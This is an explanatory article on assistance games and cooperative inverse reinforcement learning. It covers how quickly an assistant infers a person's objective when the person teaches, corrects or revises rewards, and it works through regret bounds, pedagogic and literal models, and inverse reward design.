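# How quickly an assistant learns a human's objective when the human also adapts

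## The game between a person and an assistant, and how learning speed is measured

In artificial intelligence, an assistant is a program or robot that acts for a person and aims to maximise what that person values. Nobody can write out everything they value, so the assistant has to infer it from behaviour, such as which songs the person skips, which emails they answer first and which drafts they rewrite. This differs from an ordinary statistical problem because people change what they do once they form an idea of how the assistant works, while the assistant changes what it does as it learns about them. Computer scientists study this two-sided learning with game-theory models and experiments. Much of the work concerns learning speed, meaning how many interactions pass before the assistant serves the person nearly as well as it would if it knew the objective from the start.

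In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use a music player differently when they are told what its algorithm learns from. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Before a five-minute listening session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they stayed with each song. The first group rated 11.7 songs on average and the second 6.4, although the player drew everyone's songs at random from the same pool. The listening-time group also gave about three fewer ratings than people who had received no information about the algorithm. Their instructions never mentioned ratings, so they were not simply doing what the instructions hinted at. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported similar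 habits on real platforms. Some said they ignore content they like because they fear getting too much of it later.

Most methods for learning from data assume independent samples from one fixed distribution. The listeners' ratings meet neither assumption. Their taste in music did not depend on the instructions, but their use of the buttons did, so six ratings in a session are about average in one group and roughly half the average in the other. If a service trains on people who think likes matter and then switches to timing how long they listen, the distribution changes. The samples are not independent either, because what a person does today depends on how the assistant interpreted what they did yesterday.

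Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) explain in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* that an algorithm that treats the user as part of its surroundings assumes those surroundings respond to a given action in the same way every time, apart from random variation. When the user's behaviour shifts, that assumption fails and the usual guarantees of convergence no longer hold. Adaptation can still help the assistant. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) proves that, for a simple recommender with a fixed strategy, the platform never earns less from a user who adapts than from one who does not. But when the platform wants to change its algorithm, data collected under the old one are a poor guide to how the same user will respond to the new one.

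### Inferring an objective from behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each situation and action, and a higher number means a better outcome for the person. Its unknown parameters, written θ, are the person's objective. A policy is a rule for acting: for every situation it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The assistant begins with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ before any evidence. After seeing the person take action *a*, it turns the prior into a posterior by Bayes' rule:

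p(θ | a) ∝ p(a | θ) × p(θ)

The factor p(a | θ) is the human model, the assistant's assumption about how people with each objective behave. Gori and colleagues use the example of an email client that does not know whether its user cares more about work messages or social ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the client starts at even odds and assumes that work-minded people open a work message first 80 percent of the time and sociable people 40 percent. One click on a work message then raises the probability that the user is work-minded from 1/2 to 2/3. If users have noticed that the client sorts the inbox by their first clicks, sociable people might open work messages first only 10 percent of the time. The same click should then raise the probability to 8/9. A client that still assumes 40 percent only reaches 2/3, so it learns more slowly than the user's behaviour allows.

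Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Even a perfect demonstration of one task cannot identify the reward function, because infinitely many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For example, watching someone park on an empty street does not show how much they would mind boxing in a neighbour's car.

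The word "optimal" raises a second problem, because it means the person does the task as well as possible, as if no robot were there. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) call this the demonstration-by-expert assumption in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Softer versions let the person make errors, with better actions more likely than worse ones, but still assume the person ignores the observer. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make coffee. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, but the standard method allows for neither.

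### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat both parties as players. Their model, which they named cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and which later papers call an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set of world states, *S*;
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant;
- a transition rule, *T*, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
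- a set of possible objectives, Θ, from which the game takes one θ that only the person observes;
- a reward function, *R*, which depends on the state, both actions and θ, and which pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution, *P*₀, over the first state and θ, which both players know and which serves as the assistant's prior;
- a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

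A draw from *P*₀ fixes the first state and θ. In each round, both players see the state, act, and then see each other's action. Both receive the reward, and the game moves to the next state. The person's policy can use θ and the whole history of states and actions, while the assistant's policy can use only the history. Rewards count toward the assistant's score, but the assistant cannot observe them because the history does not include them.

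Later papers vary these rules. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the person move first at each step so that the assistant can respond at once. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets θ change from round to round. The assistant sees the reward after it acts, but never sees θ.

The person teaches and the assistant learns because they share a reward, although the definition of the game requires neither. An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows this. The person first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, and the assistant's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1.

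An expert who ignores the assistant makes two staples whenever θ is below one half. An assistant that assumes such an expert, and sees two staples, concludes that θ lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Its best move is to act on the mean, 0.25, and make 90 staples. If θ is really 0.48, that batch is worth 46.8, and 50 of each would have been worth 50. The person can prevent the loss by making one paperclip and one staple. The mixed pair is worth 1.00 to them against 1.04 for two staples, but it leads the assistant to make 50 of each. Giving up 0.04 gains 3.2. The assistant, for its part, can collect the extra reward only with a policy that depends on what the person made, which is all that "a reason to learn" means here. (In the older field of optimal teaching, fast learning is the goal in itself; in this game the person teaches only as far as it pays.)

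Once people depart from expert play, every action means something different. If everyone with θ between 1/3 and 2/3 makes the mixed pair, choosing two staples implies a θ below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6 instead of 1/4. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call it a distinctive feature of assistance games that the assistant's update depends on the person's entire policy, including what they would have done with some other objective. So the assistant needs to know whether the person is acting as if alone or anticipating its response.

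Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the optimal pair of policies as the pair that would perform best if the two players coordinated perfectly before the person saw θ. They concede that nobody can program a person to follow a set policy. The optimum is a standard for judging a partnership. Their paper leaves open how two separate players might reach it, or how soon.

### What counts as fast

Papers on this subject measure learning speed in different ways, and progress on one measure may not show up on another. The most direct measure is the error in the assistant's estimate of the objective, meaning its distance from the true θ. Amin and colleagues show how quickly this error can fall in favourable conditions. Their agent chooses the tasks, and the person demonstrates optimal behaviour in each one. Every demonstration reveals, for all states at once, whether the hidden reward is above or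 below a threshold the agent has set, so the agent can run a binary search. Seven demonstrations locate a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, and ten locate it to within 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε). The person in this model never adapts to the agent.

An assistant can act correctly even when its estimate of θ is inaccurate. If θ is 0.1 in the office-supplies game, an estimate of 0.25 is well off but still leads to 90 staples, which is the right batch. Counting mistakes leaves out such harmless errors. In a second setting studied by Amin and colleagues, tasks arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, and the person steps in only when the agent's policy falls short of the best by more than ε. With *d* unknown parameters, the algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes. This bound limits the total number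 of mistakes but not when they occur, so after a thousand similar tasks, the agent may still fail on the first unfamiliar one.

Regret adds up how much each choice costs. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, define it for a bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. If μ* is the average reward of the best arm and μ(t) that of the arm chosen in round *t*, the regret after *T* rounds is

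R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Every regret figure depends on its benchmark. External regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight, while assistance regret, which Ananthakrishnan and colleagues introduced, compares the two players with the best fixed pair of policies. Regret also need not correlate with the error in θ. In simulations of a robot on a grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret and two distances between the inferred and true objectives on the same runs, and found relatively little correlation among the three.

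Consistency is a weaker condition, requiring only that the average regret, *R*(*T*)/*T*, go to zero as *T* grows. It does not limit how slowly this happens. A learner whose regret grows as *T*/ln *T* is consistent, but would need about 10⁴³ rounds to bring its average regret down to 0.01.

Learning speed is measured by how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. The notation O(√T) means "at most a constant times √T, for large T", Ω(√T) means "at least a constant times √T", and a tilde over the O means that logarithmic factors are also ignored. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we ignore the constants, regret that grows as √T gives an average loss of 1/√T, which is 10 percent after 100 rounds and 1 percent after 10,000. Regret that grows as T to the power 3/4 gives an average loss of one over the fourth root of T, which takes 100 million rounds to reach 1 percent. Someone who uses an assistant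 twenty times a day would reach 1 percent after 500 days at the first rate and after nearly 14,000 years at the second. Both exponents appear in the results of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues.

The constants matter too. A constant of 10 multiplies the first waiting time by 100 and the second by 10,000.

Learning is much faster in some problems. If regret equals the natural logarithm of T, its average per round falls to 1 percent after about 650 rounds. Logarithmic growth is the best that any strategy can guarantee in an ordinary bandit, but Chan and colleagues show that an assistant can do better when the person already knows what they want. If the person's choices are independent draws from a fixed distribution and favour the best arm, an assistant that copies the most frequent choice has a finite expected regret, however long the game lasts. The proof relies on the choices being independent,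 which the music listeners' choices were not.

### Five ways a person adapts

A person can teach by choosing actions partly for what they convey, or correct by waiting for the assistant's attempt and improving on it. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, give an example of correction in which a search engine returns documents A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The engine infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This improved list need not be the best one, and the engine is never told how much either list is worth. If utility is linear in known features, and each correction closes at least a fixed fraction of the gap to the best result, the average regret over T rounds still shrinks as 1/√T. No algorithm can improve on that rate in general.

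In other models, the person is still learning their own preferences. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) describes a user who can judge an item accurately only after trying similar ones, and who sometimes picks an item to explore. Early choices therefore reflect inexperience as well as taste. In Chan and colleagues' bandit problem, the person sees the reward from each arm, while the assistant sees only which arm the person asked for. The system in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) receives even less information, only a yes or no to each recommendation.

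When a person defers to the assistant, the assistant's advice shapes the choice it then observes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, quantify this tendency as the adherence level, the probability that the person follows the machine's advice. When adherence is high, a choice that matches the advice is weak evidence about the objective, because the person might have accepted almost any advice.

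Responding to the assistant's current policy is the broadest of the five. It includes any change a person makes to their behaviour because of how they think the assistant will react, such as hiding a preference, as with the listener who ignores a song they enjoy. When the assistant is also changing its policy in response to the user, Gori and colleagues call this reciprocal adaptation.

| How the person adapts | What the assistant observes | What it does not observe |
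|---|---|---|
| Teaching | The person's actions and the state of the world | The objective; the rewards |
| Correcting | An improved version of its own output | The value of either version |
| Learning their own preferences | The option the person asks for, or a yes or no | The rewards that the person experiences |
| Deferring to advice | Whether the person follows the advice | What they would have chosen unadvised |
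| Responding to the current policy | Actions such as likes and listening time; in some models also the reward | The objective; the person's beliefs about the assistant |

The same click can belong in several rows. A "like" looks identical in the log whether the person meant it as a lesson, an experiment or a way around the algorithm. An assistant that sees rewards is partly protected from this ambiguity because it can learn which of its responses lead to high rewards without knowing why the person acted, but one that sees only choices has to infer this using its model of the human.

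## A person who teaches through action

In the office-supplies game, a person should sometimes make one paperclip and one staple instead of an expert's two staples. With the assistant's batch included, two staples lead to a total value of 92 × (1 − θ), and the mixed pair leads to 51 whatever θ is. These are equal at θ = 41/92, about 0.446. By symmetry, two paperclips become better than the mixed pair above 51/92, about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that in equilibrium the person makes the mixed pair everywhere between those values, whereas an expert makes it only at exactly 0.5. So even when the assistant expects an expert, acting like one is not always the person's best reply.

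### Demonstrations that teach

In 2016, the same researchers tested this in a larger problem by simulating a robot on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot while it observed. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and steered itself. The reward for a square was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each tied to a location that both players knew, and the weights were the objective θ. The robot inferred them using maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes the demonstrator is roughly optimal and looks for weights under which such a person would collect the same features as in the demonstration.

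One version of the simulated person was an expert who simply maximised reward. The other chose the path τ that maximised

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with objective θ. The first term is the reward for the demonstration. The second penalizes paths that would mislead the robot, with weight η.

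In one typical run, the expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that square was. The instructive demonstrator visited both high-reward areas, and the robot inferred a much better map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two demonstrators on 500 random objectives for each number of features. The instructive one did better on regret and on both measures of distance from the true objective, and the differences were highly statistically significant (F above 962 on every measure). Its advantage on the two distance measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which suggests that three weights are easier to teach with a single path than ten.

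Regret also depended on how the robot expected the person to behave, and was lowest when it assumed a moderately noisy person. If it expected random behaviour, it learned nothing from the path. If it expected near-perfect behaviour, many objectives predicted the same path, so the person could not use the path to distinguish them. In all these runs, the "person" was a program that knew the robot's learning rule. The gain came entirely from that program's behaviour, because the robot never allowed for the possibility that anyone was teaching it.

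### Planning for both players

An assistant can learn more from a person's actions if it expects the person to be teaching. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, call a person who teaches through their actions pedagogic, and an assistant that interprets those actions as teaching pragmatic. Each one's best choice depends on the other's, so Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the person's choices and the assistant's interpretation fit each other.

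The simulated person makes errors, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value to the team and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. In a simulated kitchen with four possible recipes, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic assistant cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time at β = 5. The figure was 46 percent when the person ignored the assistant's uncertainty and the assistant expected this. At β = 1, the person was so erratic that the figures were 29 and 24 percent.

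There can be more than one fixed point. Pressing a blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", and either convention is a fixed point if both players expect it, even though the first is more natural.

Finding the best pair of policies also takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplified it by imagining a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a table with one action for every objective they might have. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of one agent planning when part of the state is hidden. Only θ is hidden here, so some optimal assistant policy depends only on the current state and the posterior over θ.

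The number of tables makes the problem hard to solve. With three actions and six possible recipes there are 3⁶ = 729 tables, and the assistant's own three actions bring the coordinator's options to 2,187 at every step. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential factor. A Bellman update calculates the value of a plan from the values of what could follow it. Their version uses the fact that the person knows the objective, so once the assistant's future plan is fixed, the solver can work out directly what a person with each θ would do. It keeps the table of those responses and discards the rest. This reduces the coordinator's options from 2,187 to three, one for each of the assistant's actions, and the solution is still optimal.

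In 2018 tests with two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the modified method took 0.11. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the modified method solved a six-recipe problem in 0.31 seconds. Combined with approximate solvers, the modified method handled a kitchen with about 10¹⁰ states, though the 2025 system AssistanceZero has since handled far larger problems. The modified method also works for people who make errors, as long as their choices depend on the long-run values of their actions.

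The solutions contained behaviour that nobody had programmed. In one game the person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the assistant begins by preparing meat. The person then prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the assistant can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. This pair of policies always produced the right meal, while a literal person with a literal assistant failed up to half the time.

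### How many actions a lesson takes

A smaller example shows how teaching changes the speed of learning. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a robot that knows it may walk on pavement and has to learn from a demonstration whether it may also walk on grass. Under objective 1, grass is fine, so crossing the grass (action *a*) and keeping to the pavement (action *b*) are equally good. Under objective 2, only *b* is acceptable. Suppose the robot initially considers the two objectives equally likely.

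A literal person acts as if nobody were learning from them. With objective 1 they choose *a* or *b* at random, and with objective 2 they always choose *b*. After one *b*, the probability of objective 2 is

1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3.

Each further *b* doubles the odds, so the probability is 4/5 after two and 8/9 after three. It passes 99 percent after seven but never reaches certainty. If the objective is 1, the first *a* reveals it, but the chance of seeing only *b* in *n* actions is 2⁻ⁿ, or about 3 percent after five.

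A person who teaches always chooses *a* under objective 1, so *b* can only mean objective 2. An assistant that knows this can identify the objective from one action. The person loses nothing by teaching, because *a* is as good as *b* under objective 1.

The pragmatic assistant goes wrong when the person is literal. Someone who doesn't mind the robot using the grass may walk on the pavement for no particular reason, and the assistant then concludes with certainty that grass is forbidden. This happens half the time under objective 1. If the person crosses the grass the next day, Bayes' rule cannot correct the mistake, because the assistant has already given objective 1 a probability of zero. Allowing for a slip in one action out of a hundred does not solve the problem. Each *a* then multiplies the odds of objective 1 by 99 and each *b* divides them by 99, so the assistant keeps switching between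 the two objectives because this person does both actions equally often.

A literal assistant paired with a person who teaches does much better. It underestimates how much evidence each *b* provides, but it always leans toward the right objective. The table gives the chance that the assistant in each pairing picks the right objective, averaged over both objectives. Each assistant picks the objective it considers more probable, and the pragmatic assistant treats the first action as conclusive.

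| Person | Assistant | Right after 1 action | Right after 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pragmatic | 100% | 100% |
| Teaches | Literal | 100% | 100% |
| Literal | Literal | 75% | 98% |
| Literal | Pragmatic | 75% | 75% |

In this example, pragmatic interpretation helps by making the assistant confident sooner. An assistant that must be 95 percent sure before it acts needs to see five *b*s if it interprets them literally, but only one if it knows the person is teaching.

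Teaching can speed up learning only so far. If the person has *k* actions to choose from, one action conveys at most log₂ *k* bits about the objective on average, because the information in a choice cannot exceed the uncertainty about which choice it will be. With two actions, the limit is one bit. The teaching person in the grass example reaches this limit, while the literal person's first action conveys about 0.31 bits. Singling out one of 1,000 equally likely objectives takes about 10 bits, so the person needs at least ten actions if they choose between two options each time, and at least three if they choose among ten.

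The same arithmetic explains why letting the person choose what to teach can help. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a robot that learns from comparisons between two outcomes. When the robot picks the pair and the person says which is better, the answer gives at most one bit of information on average. A person who picks the pair has many more possible messages, and can choose one that eliminates, say, three quarters of the remaining objectives, which gives two bits. In simulations with 10 to 30 unknown weights, the robot needed about 1.6 rounds per weight to reach a set accuracy when it picked the pairs, and about 0.8 when they were picked by a teacher who knew exactly what it had learned.

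### Settling the objective in one round

The most recent theoretical result asks when a single action is enough. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start from a literal person and reason upwards through a literal assistant, a person who teaches that assistant, and a pragmatic assistant that interprets this teaching. They stop there. Their algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, works as follows:

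1. Compute how a person with each objective would act if they were alone.
2. For each action, compute what a literal assistant would infer and how it would respond, with some noise in the response.
3. For each objective, find the person's best actions given those responses.
4. Check that no action is best for two different objectives, and that each one, followed by the ideal response, earns as much as the team would if the assistant had known the objective all along.

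If both checks pass, the algorithm returns a code that links each action to one objective, and the assistant uses it to interpret the person's actions. If either fails, the algorithm returns no code. The fourth step is needed because choosing the best teaching action separately for each objective can give two objectives the same action. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) points out that this kind of selection is not guaranteed to distinguish every hypothesis.

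Games that pass are called action-separable. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in these games the resulting policies are optimal for all remaining play, and that the team earns as much as if the assistant had known θ from the start. The guarantee holds for a given state and prior, in the limit where both players choose without error. Computation grows only in proportion to the number of objectives times the number of actions each player has. Starting from literal behaviour also deals with the problem of the red and blue buttons, because both players can separately work out the same starting point and arrive at the same code.

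The class is narrow. Each objective needs its own action, so a person with two possible actions cannot signal three objectives in one step, as the ceiling on bits implies. Signaling must also not reduce the person's immediate reward. The office-supplies game does not meet this condition, because at θ = 0.48 the informative choice reduces that reward by 0.04.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method on a computed example, with no human participants, in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already in place, and each player adds one more. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. This has the same structure as the grass example, and placing a block at the side corresponds to action *b*. If a literal robot gives the first shape a prior probability of *p*, seeing the person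 place a block at the side raises that probability to at most 2*p*/(1 + *p*). When *p* is below one third, this is less than one half, so the robot builds the second shape whatever the person does, and no turns remain to correct it. For any prior strictly between 0 and 1, the pragmatic robot interprets the same move as a clear request for the first shape and completes it.

That result depends heavily on the person choosing without error. Someone who wants the second shape, when the robot already thinks it 99 percent likely, should place their block on top so that a block at the side keeps its meaning. But the literal robot they imagine teaching would probably get the shape right either way. With the settings in the paper (and noise of 1 in the robot's response), the formulas give the top block an advantage of only 0.017 points in a game worth 2. At β = 5, the person would choose it 52 percent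 of the time. If the robot instead starts at even odds, the advantage is 1.08 points and the person would choose the top block more than 99 percent of the time. The code is therefore least reliable when the robot is most confident, which is also when a literal robot most needs correcting.

### Whether people teach, and whether to assume it

People change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two online experiments with 60 participants each. In the first, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. When one route identified the goal more clearly than another, participants whose bonus depended on a partner chose the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, against 1.05 for the other group.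 They chose it more often even though reaching the goal would have revealed it anyway.

The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour could be safe or lose the player two points, which gives eight possible reward functions, and participants knew which one applied. Participants who were only doing the task took efficient routes, while those showing it to another person wandered across several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them. The showing group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group, but both groups won the same number of points. A standard algorithm that treats every path as an expert's recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths. In both experiments, the person being shown the task never replied, so the results are evidence that people teach, but they do not measure how fast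 two adapting players learn.

Malik and colleagues ran a pilot in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. The participants knew that one of them, the pragmatic robot, expected to be taught. The robots did about equally well with two to four recipes, but the pragmatic one was clearly more successful with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots. Ten participants had technical backgrounds, however, and may have been unusually good at guessing what a robot could infer.

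If people teach, it seems natural to build assistants that expect it. Milli and Dragan argue that this is the riskier choice. They prove that in any game where both players receive the same payoff, the four pairings rank in a fixed order. The proof has three steps:

- The pragmatic assistant is the best response to a person who teaches, so with that person it does at least as well as a literal assistant.
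- A person who teaches a literal assistant does at least as well as a literal person would with the same assistant.
- The literal assistant is the best response to a literal person, so with that person it does at least as well as a pragmatic one.

Together, these steps imply that mistaking a teacher for a literal person is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a teacher. The table for the grass example follows this order.

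Milli and Dragan then tested the four pairings on the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues. The result went further than the theorem, because the literal assistant was at least as accurate as the pragmatic one even with participants who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people vary. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of the participants who were trying to teach, while the literal model fit better for 89.7 percent of those who were just doing the task. But when Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell only to 90 percent, so it would still have been ahead. The participants must also have departed from the model in ways that the study did not identify.

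A blend of the two models predicted the person's demonstrations far better than either alone, but it did not improve the assistant's inferences. Milli and Dragan show why with an example of nine observations. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as likely as the other does, but by Bayes' rule it gives the true objectives a joint probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 under the other. Fitting a model to predict actions from objectives can therefore make it worse at inferring objectives from actions.

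Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that pragmatic assistants may be more sensitive to assumptions about the person. They argue that such assistants also respond more strongly to what the person does, which gives the person more control over the outcome. The block game partly supports this, because in it a literal robot with a strong prior leaves the person no way to get the first shape. But the extra control is useful only to someone who knows the code, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether people find it. For an assistant that will have many interactions with many different users, the evidence from people favours literal interpretation. A pragmatic assistant makes most sense when the person has few chances to act and knows that the assistant expects to be taught.

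Both sides of this argument agree that it helps when the person teaches. In simulations by Malik and colleagues, teams succeeded more than 90 percent of the time when the person taught, averaged over four kinds of assistant. When the person acted literally, teams succeeded about 70 percent of the time if the person made no errors and about 40 percent of the time otherwise. With a person who taught, one of the literal assistants did as well as the pragmatic ones.

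Teaching is also a skill that people can learn. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) gave novices guidance on how to teach a robot a movement with only eight demonstrations. The robot's learning performance improved by 89 percent on the skill the novices had practised and by 70 percent on skills they had not seen.

Even a skilled teacher needs to know what the assistant has already learned. When Mirenzi and Admoni had four simulated teachers take turns without seeing each other's lessons, teaching took 1.1 rounds per weight instead of 0.8, because the teachers repeated things the robot had already learned. It took about 0.95 rounds when the robot opened each teacher's turn with an example chosen to correct that teacher's beliefs about what it had learned. They then asked 101 people to teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, alternating with a simulated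 teacher whose lessons they could not see. The same kind of example brought the robot's final estimate closer to the true objective than no example did, and closer than an example that only summarised the robot's beliefs. Both effects were small, at 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations.

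## A person who revises a reward or corrects mistakes

Many people convey their objective to a machine through reward functions or corrections, without ever demonstrating the behaviour they want. An engineer writes a reward function, watches what the robot does, and edits the function until the behaviour looks right. Someone who uses the finished robot mostly leaves it alone and steps in when it gets something wrong. Reward functions and corrections are both evidence about θ, and how fast an assistant can learn from them depends on what it assumes about the person who supplies them.

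### Treating a reward function as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt, so her reward function has no penalty for lava, and a robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way. Her function is a proxy for her true objective, which means that it leads to good behaviour in the environment she wrote it for (the training environment) but may be wrong elsewhere. Inverse reward design means inferring the true objective from the proxy and the training environment.

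The human model assumes that Alice expects the robot to optimise whatever proxy she writes, and that she tends to pick proxies whose results in training are good by her true objective. Let φ(w) be the features that the robot collects in training when it optimises the proxy w. The probability that someone with objective θ writes w is then

P(w | θ) = exp(β θ · φ(w)) / Z(θ)

where β measures how reliably Alice picks a good proxy. The normalising term Z(θ) is the sum of exp(β θ · φ(w′)) over every proxy w′ that she could have written. By Bayes' rule,

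p(θ | w) ∝ p(θ) × exp(β θ · φ(w)) / Z(θ).

An example with invented numbers shows the effect of Z(θ). Let β be 1, and suppose the training map has two routes, a detour over dirt and a shortcut over grass. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot along either one. The detour is worth −2 because it takes longer. The shortcut is worth 0 if grass is harmless and −4 if it is bad. Alice writes the proxy that leads to the detour. The numerator is e⁻² whether or not grass is bad, so the assistant can't learn about grass from it alone. Z(θ) also includes the shortcut she turned down, whose value does depend on grass. If grass is harmless, the chance that she writes the detour proxy is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁰), or 12 percent. If grass is bad, it is e⁻²/(e⁻² + e⁻⁴), or 88 percent. Starting from even odds, the assistant becomes 88 percent sure that grass is bad.

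Now suppose that crossing lava is worth either +10 or −10, with equal probability. Neither training route contains lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero for every proxy, in both the numerator and Z(θ). The assistant's posterior therefore stays at even odds, which reflects that it has learned nothing about lava, whereas a literal robot treats the missing penalty as a reward of zero for lava.

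The robot has to take that uncertainty into account when it plans. The average of +10 and −10 is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward still crosses the lava to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning, in which the robot samples objectives from the posterior and chooses the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. This keeps the robot out of the lava, but they point out that it would also keep it away from an unfamiliar pot of gold.

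Z(θ) takes a lot of computation because the robot must solve a planning problem for every proxy in the sum. One shortcut is to sum over a random sample of proxies. Another is to have the robot work out how it would behave under the given proxy, treat that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them.

In simulations with no lava in training and 5 percent lava in testing, the robot that used this inference stepped on lava less often than the one that took its reward literally. It did so even with no lava detector and only 50 raw sensor readings per square. The task was much harder when a classifier trained on the three familiar terrains had already labelled each square, because the classifier could label lava as the target. A program supplied the proxy rewards, and the robot saw only one per run, so these results don't show how learning speeds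 up or slows down over repeated interactions.

### A designer who expects the inference

The likelihood assumes that a person writes a reward for a robot that will follow it literally. Once Alice has watched the robot act cautiously instead, she has reasons to write her rewards differently, and the likelihood no longer describes how she chooses them.

Suppose Alice remembers lava and adds a penalty of −10. The assistant ignores the number because any lava weight would have produced the same behaviour in training. If Alice would write that penalty nine times out of ten when lava is bad and one time in ten when it is good, the assistant should conclude that lava is bad with probability 90 percent. Instead, it stays at its prior of 50 percent however often she rewrites the weight. To change that estimate, she has to put lava in the training environment.

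Her adjustments can also mislead the assistant. If she writes a proxy that sends the robot over the grass just because she finds the robot too cautious, the formula still gives an 88 percent probability that grass is harmless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners interpret an utterance by considering what else the speaker could have said. In this comparison, Alice speaks as if the robot will take her literally, and the assistant takes this into account. If she starts anticipating the assistant's inference, the two are again one level of reasoning apart, like the mismatched pairs in the grass example. A designer who knew exactly how the assistant infers could still choose the proxy that works best with it, so knowing more need not hurt her. But the assistant's probabilities would be wrong, and its caution depends on them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues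 treat designers' errors as independent and random, and leave systematic errors and tests with people for future work. The later studies covered in the next part also simulate a designer who does not anticipate the inference.

### Asking about more than one reward

A finished proxy shows only which behaviour the designer considers best in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an agent that buys flights. Alice wants cheap flights, but would pay $5 more to avoid a layover and $3 more to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy until the agent picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop, and then stops, without having considered overnight flights. The assistant can learn her preference about them by offering her two proxies that both ignore layovers. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight.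 Neither proxy is what she wants, but her choice between them shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

Active inverse reward design replaces the single proxy with a series of such queries. Each one offers a short list of proxies, and the designer picks the one that works best in training. The assistant chooses the query Q with the highest expected information gain,

gain(Q) = H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | Q, θ)],

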